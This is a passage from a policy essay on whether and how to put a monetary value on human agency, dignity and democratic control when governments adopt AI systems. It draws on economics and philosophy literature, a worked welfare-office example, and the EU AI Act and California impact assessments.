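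In their preferred version, becoming a democracy raises output per person by 0.787% in the first year. The gain then builds up, because about 96.3% of any increase in output carries over to the next year. The total in the long run is

*0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%*

Most of this gain arrives within 25 to 30 years. Acemoglu and colleagues also used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to isolate transitions that were not caused by a country's own economy, and found a gain of about 25% after 25 years. Their main estimates for the same period range from 8.5% to 29.5%, and the lowest is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier research often found no benefit, which they attribute partly to studies not accounting for the recessions that precede democratisation.

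These figures can go into the formula for the oversight rule. Suppose a country that loses its democracy also loses the 20% gain, in equal steps over 25 years. Output then falls by a further 0.8% of its original level each year, and each of these steps is permanent. At the Basel Committee's discount rate of 5%, the loss is

*0.8 × 14.1 × 21 = 237*

or 237% of a year's output, where 14.1 is the discounted value of 25 annual steps and 21 converts a permanent loss into a single sum. The lowest and highest estimates give about 100% and 350%. Reducing the annual probability of such a loss by one percentage point would therefore be worth between 1% and 3.5% of output a year, well above the assumed cost of the rule, 0.5%. On these figures the rule would pass even if nobody valued democracy for its own sake.

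The weakest step is applying this history to an economy run largely by AI. Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracies probably grow faster because they invest more, provide better schooling and health care, carry out economic reforms and have less unrest. The effect is larger in countries where more people have attended secondary school. Several of these advantages depend on people being productive workers. If AI did most of the work, a government could neglect schools and clinics without losing much output, and the 20% effect might disappear.

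The estimate also treats losing democracy as the exact reverse of gaining it. It depends mainly on whether a country holds competitive elections and limits its leaders' power, so, like V-Dem's index, it could miss a loss of control to AI that left these institutions in place. The range from 100% to 350% is reasonable for the end of electoral democracy in an economy that still relies on human labour, but not for every form of disempowerment.

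### Asking people directly

People's behaviour reveals little about how much they value self-government, so economists could ask them what they would pay to keep it. Environmental economists have used such surveys for decades and have run into problems that could arise here too.

One problem with asking people what they would pay for something is that their answers barely change with the amount of it. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues reported asking separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which works out to 4 cents a bird for the first group and about 0.04 cents for the last. People seemed to be expressing their general concern about birds.

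People asked to pay for keeping human control over benefit decisions might offer about $80 whether the rule covered one city or the whole country. An analyst could then report that they cared about the issue, but could not tell from their answers how widely the rule should apply. Bank regulators could at least compare the value of adding a seventh percentage point of capital with the value of adding an eighth.

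The value people put on something also depends on whether they are asked what they would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to some participants in an experiment and found that they typically demanded at least twice as much to sell a mug as others would pay to buy one. The gap could be far larger for a political right. A person who earns $40,000 a year can't pay $1 million to keep the vote, but could refuse $1 million to give it up.

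Asking people what they would pay for a right treats it as something they do not yet own. Citizens already have the vote, so it makes more sense to ask how much money they would accept to give it up. But income does not limit their answers, and if even one person in a hundred refuses every offer, the average is infinite. An analyst who discards that person's answer is making a moral judgment that the refusal shouldn't count, and survey design can't settle whether that judgment is right.

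Willingness to pay depends on income, which is especially awkward when valuing political rights. If two citizens would each give up 2% of their income to keep the right to appeal against an AI decision, one who earns $300,000 counts ten times as much as one who earns $30,000, which is a strange way to value a system based on equal votes. American agencies avoid a similar problem when valuing deaths by using the same value of life for rich and poor. An analyst could use the median amount, or express each amount as a share of income, but either would replace the citizens' actual willingness to pay with a judgement about fairness.

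### From small choices to a whole society

There are good reasons not to apply the experimental results to the whole economy. If people give up 8% to 15% of their earnings for control, applying the same percentages to national output would value control at $2.4 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Some of the reasons for rejecting this estimate imply that it is too high, and others that it is too low.

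Participants in the quiz experiment risked losing control over one $20 bet. They kept control of the rest of their lives and could decline to come back. People usually value the last unit of something much less than the whole supply, so losing all control could be far worse than the experiment implies. But people also willingly leave many decisions to others. For example, a patient who wants to choose a surgeon may not want to choose the surgical instruments. Multiplying the price of one decision by the number of decisions in an economy could therefore also overstate the loss.

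Scaling up is even less reliable for votes. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a voter might reasonably sell theirs for $50. If 150 million people sold their votes to the same buyer at that price, they would receive $7.5 billion, or 0.025% of output in a $30 trillion economy, and the buyer would control the government. The $50 price reflects how little one vote can do alone, but together the voters would have lost the power to remove their rulers. To value that power, an analyst would have to ask voters about losing it together, and would then face all the problems of asking people directly.

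### Which losses can have a range

A monetary range is easiest to justify for material losses. For the end of electoral democracy, an analyst could use 100% to 350% of a year's output, as long as the economy still depended on human workers. The analyst could add any extra deaths at the official value of a statistical life, because GDP does not count them. If AI did most of the work, the analyst would need a separate forecast of how the people in power would treat everyone else.

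The ability to correct mistakes can't be given its own range of monetary values. Some of its value is probably already included in the estimated effect of democracy on output, because voters can remove a government that mismanages the economy. Nobody has measured how much, so adding a separate amount would risk counting the same loss twice.

Agency in small personal decisions can be roughly valued in money. Suppose a rule lets customers stop an AI system from choosing their electricity tariff, and the choice affects savings of £300 a year. At the 8–15% from the quiz experiment, the right to choose would be worth £24 to £45 a year to an average customer. The participants were mostly students, and many put no value on control, so these figures are better for judging whether such a rule is roughly worth its cost than for deciding exactly how strict to make it.

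There is no defensible range for the monetary value of self-government for its own sake. The Swiss evidence that it makes people more satisfied did not hold up in later checks, and the voting experiment measured small violations in units of policy rather than money. Estimates of democracy's effect on output exclude this value. Any figure an analyst enters, whether zero or 10% of output, is therefore an assumption. If an AI system governed a town without mistakes, none of these methods could yet put a monetary value on the residents having no say.

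## Should agency and democracy be given a price at all?

Several philosophers and lawyers argue that even if better surveys one day produce a figure for the value of self-government, officials should not use it, because a price is the wrong way to weigh agency, dignity or a say in government. Their arguments are easier to judge with an example. A council's welfare office decides 100,000 claims a year and can replace its caseworkers with an AI system. The system is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, but nobody can explain or reverse its decisions.

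| | Caseworkers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | £20 million | £5 million |
| Families wrongly refused at first | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Refusals corrected after a challenge | 3,000 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 5,000 | 4,000 |

If each uncorrected wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm, the system avoids £1 million of harm and saves £15 million. Its measurable advantage is £16 million a year, or £160 a claim. The council has to decide whether explanation and reversal are worth that much, and whether to put a price on them to make that decision.

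### Every decision implies a price

People who favour pricing start from the fact that the council must give up either £16 million a year or the explanation and reversal that its caseworkers provide. DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), describes dollar values as an attempt to find a common measure for things that are hard to compare when somebody has to choose between them. The economist Robert Solow, replying to the same critic, suggested reading "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice". The sacrifice need not be money. If the council would otherwise spend the £16 million on home care, keeping the caseworkers means giving up that care.

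An unstated trade-off is also harder to challenge. Three economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, writing alongside DeLong, wanted officials to make trade-offs consciously, apply consistent standards, and know that others could hold them to account. The council might pay £160 a claim to let welfare claimants get an explanation, but refuse to pay £20 a case to let parents get one when a school turns their child away. Unless the two decisions differ in some important way, the council could protect more people by moving some of the money to school cases. If it never worked out either figure, nobody would notice this.

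Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, agrees that public decisions need more explicit reasons than private ones, because people who had no part in them may want to know why officials chose as they did. Sen also sees a drawback to being explicit, because people sometimes agree on a decision only if nobody spells out the grounds for it. One councillor might want to keep the caseworkers for the claimants' sake and another to save jobs, and a debate over the exact price of an explanation could break up their majority.

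In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Posner and Sunstein extend the case for pricing to moral beliefs. They see cost-benefit analysis as a procedure for promoting people's welfare, a view Posner had earlier defended in a book with the law professor Matthew Adler. People often suffer when something they believe to be wrong happens, so Posner and Sunstein want agencies to count what people would pay to prevent it. An agency that leaves this amount out treats it as zero, and its rule will be too weak.

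Posner and Sunstein also want prices to guide how strict a rule should be. American regulators estimated that it would cost companies about $5 billion to disclose their use of "conflict minerals", which finance armed groups in and around Congo, but could not quantify the benefits. Posner and Sunstein ask what the regulators should have done if a slightly more effective rule had cost $50 billion. They say that critics who reject pricing altogether have no satisfactory answer.

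A decision, however, reveals only an upper or lower limit on the price. A council that keeps its caseworkers shows at most that it values explanation and reversal at £16 million or more, and one that replaces them shows at most that it values them at £16 million or less. Even this assumes that the councillors had no other motive, such as protecting jobs. The limit is also known only after the decision. To include a price in the calculation beforehand, an analyst needs a separate reason to believe that what people would pay measures what is at stake, and most objections to pricing are objections to that belief.

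### Values without a common unit

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls two things incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. Two things are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, use "incommensurable" to mean incomparable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Raz's example of someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. Councillors might similarly say that a government willing to stop answering to claimants for £160 each has already stopped treating them as citizens. But Raz does not hold that companionship is worth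 more than money, or that a person who takes the money acts against reason. If the same is true of the welfare office, the argument gives the council a reason not to calculate, but no reason to keep the caseworkers.

Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall value of two goods sometimes serves no purpose. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would normally think about what they owe each person, without ranking the two by value. Councillors could likewise ask what they owe claimants and taxpayers, but they would still have to choose. Chang replies that people do sometimes need such comparisons, and a council with a budget to pass is a clear case.

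Chang also argues that values can be compared without a common unit. No unit measures both justice and mercy, but a state gains more legitimacy from proportionate punishment than from a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. The council can make similar judgements. Saving £1 would not justify abolishing every appeal, but saving enough to double every family's benefit might justify abolishing a second appeal that hardly anyone uses.

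But the council can't expect an exact price. Suppose the councillors have thought hard and consider neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra saving of £1,000 would make the AI system the better choice. Few councillors would change their minds for £1,000, so the options are probably not exactly equal. Chang would call them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think such comparisons are vague. Either way, there is a range of savings within which a little more money does not settle which option is better.

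Bank regulators also had a range, but theirs came largely from ignorance, and better data could narrow it. On Chang's view, the council's range would remain even if the council knew everything about both options. Chang concludes that where values are incommensurable, cost-benefit analysis is at best a crude guide to choice. That rules out any formula that would keep the caseworkers at a cost of £15.9 million and replace them at £16.1 million, but the council could still use a rough price to identify options that cost far too much.

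Sen gives a reason not to reuse even a rough price from one decision in the next. Analysts usually add up effects at fixed weights, which works best for small changes, because each further loss of something tends to matter more as people have less of it. If £160 a claim were the right value when the first of a hundred offices stopped explaining its decisions, it would probably be too low when the last one stopped.

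### Dignity and rights

A presidential order allows American agencies to consider dignity when they assess a rule. In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (2014), Bayefsky argues that they should weigh dignity against the rule's monetary cost without putting a price on it.

One practical reason not to price dignity is that it usually comes mixed with other benefits. Suppose a family has been refused £1,000 and would pay £220 for an explanation. If they think an explanation would give them a 20% chance of overturning the refusal, £200 of this is for the money they expect to win, and £20 is for being treated with respect. If they think the chance is 22%, nothing is left for respect, so an error of two percentage points in measuring their estimate could reduce the measured price of dignity from £20 to zero.

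Bayefsky's more fundamental objection is that any price, high or low, gives dignity the wrong kind of value. When people buy and sell a loaf of bread, they treat the price as its full equivalent. A council that weighs dignity without pricing it can replace its caseworkers and still recognise that claimants have lost something the savings do not make up for, which Bayefsky calls a moral remainder. That would give the council a reason to keep looking for a system whose decisions can be explained. If it had priced the loss at £50 a claim, it would have a reason to look only for such a system that cost less than that.

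The legal scholar Arden Rowell replies that people do spend money on things they consider priceless, such as a child's safety. Rowell argues that agencies should count this spending as a partial valuation, because refusing to put any figure on a good treats people as willing to spend nothing on it. Bayefsky answers that refusing to think of something in terms of money is different from being unwilling to spend money on it. This is convincing because a council can spend £16 million on caseworkers without deciding how much of that money pays for dignity.

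In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, Posner suspects that agencies can sometimes put a price on dignity. He also worries that an open-ended appeal to dignity could justify almost any rule. For example, officials could defend a pollution rule by saying that pollution sends people to hospital, where they undergo undignified procedures. Bayefsky's remedy is to describe the loss in detail. If the council says that 4,000 families a year will be wrongly refused and never learn why, the claim is specific enough for opponents to dispute, even without a price.

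Even if dignity is weighed without a price, cost can still outweigh it, and Tani, in *The Limits of the Cost-Benefit Worldview*, objects to the weighing itself. When disabled people argue that a change they need is cheap compared with its benefits, they concede that a high enough cost would be a good reason to refuse it. Tani would rather not make cost available as a reason for refusal when some interests are at stake. Drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Tani adds that cost-benefit analysis can show which available option is best but does not address whether it is wrong that people face only those options. Councillors who compare the caseworkers with the AI system might never ask why the supplier built a system that nobody can explain.

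Claims of right also have a weakness, because they tend to be all or nothing. DeLong compares a clean-air measure that lets one asthmatic stay in town but eliminates 1,000 jobs with one that helps 1,000 asthmatics but eliminates one job. Calling clean air a right does not distinguish between the two measures. Sen shows that an analyst can consider both rights and consequences, because a violated right is itself a consequence of a decision. The council could list the loss of the right to an explanation among the costs of the AI system, whether or not it puts a price on that loss.

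Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that the conditions people need in order to pursue any goals at all, such as physical safety, deserve priority over efficiency. Keating writes about physical injury, but the idea extends naturally to control over one's own life. In the welfare office, it supports both the AI system and the caseworkers. Poor families need an income to pursue their goals, so avoiding 1,000 wrong refusals, as the AI system does, has a claim to the same priority as protecting the right to an explanation. If the system saved money without reducing mistakes, Keating's principle would favour the caseworkers much more clearly.

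### Citizens and consumers

A claimant may mainly want quick and correct payment as a user of public services, but may also believe, as a citizen, that a government should explain itself to everyone it refuses. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argues that economists overlook this difference when they treat the citizen's belief as one more preference. People defend beliefs about justice with reasons, and those beliefs can be mistaken. If one resident thinks the AI system unjust and another thinks it fair, knowing that the first would pay £50 and the second £30 does not help settle who is right.

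Posner and Sunstein reply that a moral belief also affects the believer's own welfare. They describe Sam, who gives $1,000 a year to a charity that protects dolphins and is unhappy when fishing nets kill them. The deaths wrong the dolphins and also upset Sam. Willingness to pay measures only Sam's unhappiness, but that unhappiness is a real loss, and Posner and Sunstein see no reason to leave it out.

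Posner and Sunstein's reply keeps the figure but changes what it measures. If a million residents who will never claim benefits would each pay £10 to keep the caseworkers, their concern is worth £10 million, which is less than the £16 million cost. In a region with two million such residents and the same number of claimants, it would be worth £20 million, and the caseworkers would stay, even though losing them would harm the claimants equally in both regions. Posner and Sunstein would also exclude residents who think the system is wrong but are not upset by it, because those residents' own welfare does not suffer.

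Some residents might also pay to deny claimants an appeal, out of resentment. Posner and Sunstein would let regulators ignore moral beliefs that conflict with the constitution or with statutes, and they accept that wishes for other people's suffering should not count. An analyst who follows this advice has to know what rights claimants have before deciding whose money to count, so the analyst can't use what people would pay to work out what those rights should be.

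Solow accepted that a society may be willing to sacrifice more or less than the sum of what its members would sacrifice privately, but he called overlooking this difference an error of technique. The council could correct it by asking residents what tax everyone should pay to keep the caseworkers, a question closer to a referendum than to a market survey.

Acland (2021), in *What's in, what's out?*, proposes a rule that would keep many of these judgements out of the calculation. By the usual definition, analysts should count every effect that people would pay for, yet they leave out rights and the fair sharing of gains, which people would also pay for. Acland would count only effects where individuals' own preferences ought to decide, a principle economists call consumer sovereignty.

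| Effect of the AI system | Should individual preferences decide? | Counted in money? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower running costs | Yes | Yes |
| Quicker decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer families wrongly left without money | Yes, on how much each family loses | Yes |
| Which families bear the remaining mistakes | No | No |
| No right to an explanation or reversal | No | No |
| Less control by elected councillors | No | No |

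The "no" answers depend on moral views that are not part of the boundary itself. A libertarian might say that claimants should be free to give up an explanation in return for £100, just as customers can let a company choose their electricity tariff. The case for not pricing democratic control is stronger, because a resident who gave it up would weaken it for everyone else. Despite this gap, Acland's proposal is probably the most useful one for officials, since it keeps prices for the effects they suit. It rules out using willingness to pay to decide whether claimants should have a right to an explanation, but the council would still need to know how much each way of providing one would cost.

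### Preferences that adapt

Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, argues that markets, laws and political institutions shape what people want, so preferences are not fixed facts for economists to discover. People who have grown dependent on a system may therefore report little loss from disempowerment.

An analyst who prices a right by how much people value it can end up recommending whichever arrangement people are used to. Claimants who are used to caseworkers might value the right to an explanation at £200 a claim, or £20 million in total. That is more than the £16 million the caseworkers cost, so the analyst would advise the council to keep them. If the council replaced them anyway, most claimants ten years later would never have dealt with a caseworker. They might value an explanation at £5 a claim, or £500,000 in total, and the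 same analyst would advise against bringing the caseworkers back.

A change in preferences does not always indicate harm. People got used to lifts without attendants, and hardly anyone thinks this distorted their judgement. Claimants might stop caring about explanations because the system treats them well. Before dismissing the caseworkers, the council could ask people who have dealt with both kinds of office, but somebody would still have to judge which preferences were sound. High satisfaction would not be enough to show this, because people can be pleased with a system that has misled them, as the ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggest.

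Silverman goes too far in concluding there is "nothing to discern" in what people would pay. A taste for spicy food may come from someone's upbringing and still be a fact about them. As Silverman says, political institutions shape preferences too, so voters who depend on an AI system might vote to keep it as readily as they would refuse to pay for an alternative. Adaptation is therefore a reason to value a loss before it happens and to distrust low valuations made afterwards. This limits pricing but doesn't rule it out when a council dismisses its caseworkers on a known date. The problem is much more serious when disempowerment is gradual, because people may adapt at every step and researchers may never find a clear "before".

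### Pricing democracy from within

Residents use an elected council to decide what to value, as well as to get services they already value. They argue about how much to spend on welfare, and about whether it is worse to wrongly deny a family benefits or to wrongly pay them. Silverman says the function of democratic institutions is to form and debate a society's values, and asks what use democracy would be if economists could measure those values instead.

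Pricing democratic control by what people would pay for it today is circular. That amount depends on their incomes, their rights and what they know, and elected governments can change all three. An analyst who uses it as the price treats these conditions as fixed, even though people use democratic control to change them.

A small town shows how this affects the figures. Sixty residents earn £20,000 and would give up 5% of their income to keep an elected council, while forty earn £100,000 and would give up 1%. Together they would pay

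*60 × £1,000 + 40 × £1,000 = £100,000*

If they had already used the council to redistribute income until everyone had £52,000, then at the same percentages they would pay

*60 × £2,600 + 40 × £520 = £176,800*

The council has the same powers in both cases, but their price is 77% higher if the poorer residents have already used them. An analyst would have to decide how the town should share its income before saying which price is right, but that decision belongs to the council.

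The welfare office raises the same difficulty. Residents might elect new councillors who consider a wrongful refusal three times as bad as their predecessors did. Caseworkers could respond by giving more families the benefit of the doubt. If nobody understands how the AI system weighs evidence, the new councillors may be unable to make it follow their policy, or even to check whether it does. The £16 million figure could not include this loss of control because it was based on the old council's view of how bad a wrongful refusal is.

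Economists can price an option to change course when everyone agrees on what would count as an improvement. An economist might describe the town's loss as the loss of such an option, but here the voters may change their standard for improvement. An analyst would have to pick one standard in order to value the voters' freedom to switch between standards.

Posner and Sunstein reply differently to people who would put democratic values ahead of willingness to pay. They argue that when a law lets officials choose how strict to be, democratic values are too abstract to settle the choice. This is true of many routine decisions, including some about democracy. A council considering a twentieth polling station can sensibly compare its cost with the number of extra people who would vote. But if the council decides against the station and voters complain, it can open it next year. Posner and Sunstein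 also accept that people may leave moral priorities to their representatives, in which case political decisions could be better evidence of people's views than what people spend.

The circularity argument therefore rules out pricing when a decision would take away people's power to reconsider it, and only limits pricing in other cases. The argument does not show that the council must keep its caseworkers. Residents could vote for the AI system knowing both the £16 million saving and what they were giving up, and their vote would have an authority that a survey of what they would pay does not. That authority would extend to later residents only if they could still reverse the decision. Once the council had lost the staff and knowledge to run the office without the system, another vote might not be enough to bring the caseworkers back.

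## How have governments weighed these harms in AI rules so far?

When the European Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021, it had to justify rules for systems much like the one the welfare office was considering. It estimated what compliance would cost companies, but not the value of the rights the law would protect. California's privacy regulator claimed a benefit of $282 billion over ten years for a package that included rules on automated decisions, but none of that sum came from giving people more control over those decisions.

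### What the European Commission priced

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. In its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the law, the European Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to requirements for all AI. It preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

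Officials estimated the cost of each requirement by multiplying the time an average company would spend on it by an hourly wage.

| Requirement | Cost for an average system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Suppliers that do not already follow standard practice |
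| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | Organisation using the system |

The first three items add up to €10,780. Officials expected companies to do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. They called this 4–5% of the development cost, though it is closer to 4%. The highest estimate of EU investment in AI by 2025 was €65 billion, and 4–5% of that is about €3 billion. Officials guessed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, so the law would cost suppliers between €100 million and €500 million. Outside inspections of some systems would add about €100 million.

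The Commission left human oversight, the duty most closely concerned with human control, out of these headline totals because its cost falls on the organisations that use AI and not on suppliers. It did estimate that cost, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user. If €65 billion were spent on AI systems at €170,000 each, it would pay for about 382,000, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. With one user for each high-risk system, oversight would cost roughly €95 million to €460 million a year. That is about as much as all the suppliers' requirements put together, and it recurs every year.

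The European Commission described most of the benefits in words. A summary table attached to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "Not quantifiable", meaning impossible to calculate. It lists greater trust in AI as "Not directly quantifiable", meaning calculable in theory with much more data or many assumptions. Like the UK government's "unmonetisable", "Not quantifiable" could mean either that no method exists or that there is an objection in principle to using one. The table also puts safety in the same row as rights, although governments routinely put a price on deaths.

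The assessment does cite one large benefit in euros. The European Parliament's research service estimated that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national rules. The gain would come from sparing companies from having to follow different laws in each country, so the estimate does not measure how well the rules protect people.

Commission officials also considered covering all AI, which would have cost about €3 billion, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for inspections. They accepted that this might protect rights better, but rejected it because they thought the extra benefit would be small and the burden could prevent useful low-risk AI, such as tools that detect bias. Bank regulators weighed each extra percentage point of capital in a similar way, but they put a number on the benefit. The Commission's judgement is plausible, since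 AI systems such as spam filters rarely threaten anyone's rights, but it helps much less in deciding whether 5% or 15% of systems should count as high-risk.

In one passage, the European Commission considered a supplier that might find recruitment software profitable only if it did not have to stop the software from discriminating against women. Officials wrote that respect for the right to non-discrimination "prevails over the loss of economic activity". They treated that right as a fixed limit rather than a benefit to weigh against the supplier's profit.

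The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. It wanted a fuller set of options, a clearer account of how the law would fit with other AI legislation, and better evidence on whether the costs would shut out small firms. It approved the revised draft in March 2021 but still complained that officials had not clearly justified their cost figures. The Board also asked them to justify the list of high-risk systems and to define what success would look like. It did not ask in either opinion for a value for the rights at stake or an estimate of how many violations the law would prevent.

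### The argument over 17%

On the day it proposed the law, the Commission also published a supporting study by outside consultants, which put the cost of compliance at 17% of investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. That is about four times the Commission's own figure. The study counted all five costs in the table, which add up to €29,277, or 17% of €170,000. The Commission left out robustness and human oversight, then subtracted the third of the remaining work that it expected suppliers to do anyway.

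Critics preferred the higher percentage. The American think tank ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) predicted significant costs for European businesses and consumers. A Commission spokesperson told Tech Monitor that companies already had to make their products robust and accurate to sell them. Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the report, replied that this, if true, undermined the need for the law. The spokesperson answered that rights and safety could not depend on companies' goodwill.

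Mueller had found a gap in the Commission's reasoning. Suppose 90 of 100 suppliers already test their recruitment software for discrimination. A rule that requires testing imposes a cost only on the other ten, but it also protects only the people who apply for jobs through those ten. An estimate that subtracts existing good practice from the cost should therefore subtract it from the benefit too. The law could still be worthwhile, because the ten suppliers that don't test may do most of the harm. The Commission had no figure for the benefit, so it never had to adjust the benefit for existing good practice.

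Another dispute concerned small firms. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued that setting up a quality-management system could cut a typical small company's profits by 40%. For a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, that would be €400,000, about 60 times the Commission's estimate for a single AI system. The Commission had assumed that companies facing outside inspection already had quality-management systems. That assumption is reasonable for an established maker of medical devices, but less so for a start-up.

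### Duties in place of prices

The AI Act imposes duties to address several of the harms that the Commission did not price. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

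The welfare office's AI system would fail this test however much money it saved, because nobody could reverse its decisions. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to check each decision, and the Commission did not assume this in its cost estimate, which allowed for about a tenth of one full-time job. In a working year of 1,700 hours, that is 170 hours, or about six seconds for each of the office's 100,000 claims. Spending ten minutes on every claim would take nearly ten full-time staff. In 170 hours, an overseer could check a sample of decisions and look for patterns, but most families would never have a person consider their case.

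Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the Act but warn that overseers who lack training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they make decisions look legitimate without properly examining them. Another article of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with all three, but it does not limit how many cases one person may handle.

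Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator. The European Parliament added this duty during negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 estimates do not include its cost.

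Article 27 requires the organisations that will use a system to describe its harms. Because they know how they will use it, they can be much more specific than legislators. The welfare office could report that it expected to refuse 4,000 families wrongly and could not explain why. But the article sets no level of harm at which an organisation must abandon its plans, and no method for comparing the harm with the savings. Unless the system broke another rule, the office could write an honest assessment and go ahead.

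### The postponement of 2026

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 27, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. There is no record yet, then, of how well the two articles work.

The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a wider package of amendments to digital laws, which it expected to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity laws, so the postponement accounts for only part of it. It also leaves out the protection people lose while the duties are on hold, since it includes only the administrative work that organisations avoid.

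An analyst could count some of what people lose even without putting a price on it. An office that decides 100,000 claims a year will decide about 133,000 during the 16-month delay, with no duty under the Act to make them reversible. The strongest argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and rules without standards might have cost more and protected people less. That argument supports a smaller estimate of the lost protection, but it doesn't justify leaving the loss out of the analysis.

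### California's $282 billion

California's rules cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those in hiring, lending or housing. People have the right to know about the technology, to find out how a business used it on them and, in many cases, to opt out. The same package requires cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. The obligations began on 1 January 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025), though businesses have longer to meet some of them.

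The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of the package at $4.8 billion over ten years and its benefits at $282 billion, or nearly $59 for every dollar spent. The only benefit it measures in dollars is a reduction in cybercrime.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, set out the method for an earlier draft of the rules. They started with losses that Californians had reported to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware and identity theft, and projected that reported losses would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036. They assumed that victims report only 20% of losses and that audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6%. The benefit in 2027, in billions of dollars, is

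*2.4 / 0.2 × 0.126 = 1.5*

and the same calculation gives 66.3 for 2036.

The evidence behind these inputs is thin. The 20% comes from the victims of a single ransomware group. The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey in which companies that seriously failed to comply with existing security rules had costlier data breaches than average. Those companies may have differed from the rest in many other ways, and the survey is weak evidence of how much an audit would reduce harms such as the hijacking of phone numbers.

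The growth projection matters even more. Behnke and colleagues divided the total past growth in losses by the number of years, and then appear to have compounded the result. If losses had risen fivefold in seven years, this method would give a growth rate of 57% a year, whereas the true compound rate is 26%. Over the next nine years, losses would grow 58-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. Their projection implies total losses of $526 billion in 2036, about an eighth of what California's economy now produces in a year. In the agency's final figures, the last year accounts for $111 billion of the $282 billion. CalChamber, which represents businesses that would have to pay for the rules, objected in *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) that the assessment grossly overestimated future cybercrime, and it was probably right about this.

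Behnke and colleagues found no data they could use to put a monetary value on the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so they described the benefits in words. They wrote that people would have more control over their personal information, businesses would discriminate less in hiring, and consumers could avoid prices based on their personal profiles. They counted all 39 million Californians as affected but did not estimate how many unfair decisions the rules would prevent.

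CMC (2024), a consultancy whose report CalChamber used, broke down the $3.5 billion that the draft package would cost in its first year. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.1 billion, and notices and opt-outs for automated decisions for $0.8 billion. The rules on automated decisions had no priced benefits, so on the priced figures alone they would have produced a net loss equal to their full cost, as the oversight rule did when an analyst counted only output. They appeared worthwhile only because the agency assessed them together with the cybersecurity rules.

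The final statement also compares the adopted rules with two alternatives.

| Option | Benefit over ten years ($ billion) | Cost over ten years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Less strict alternative | 60.1 | 7.8 |
| Adopted rules | 282 | 4.8 |
| Stricter alternative | 186 | 19.6 |

The less strict alternative costs more than the adopted rules, and the stricter one prevents less cybercrime. Neither result is believable, so nobody could use this table to decide how strict the rules should be. The figures for the alternatives probably date from the earlier draft, which covered more businesses and activities.

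The agency made that decision in May 2025, when it narrowed the draft. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), this cut the estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency dropped the requirement that businesses assess the risks of profiling people for behavioural advertising, and deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement in automated decisions. In its economic statement, the agency gave no figure for the protection lost and said only that the package's unquantified benefits are "much more significant" than its unquantified costs.

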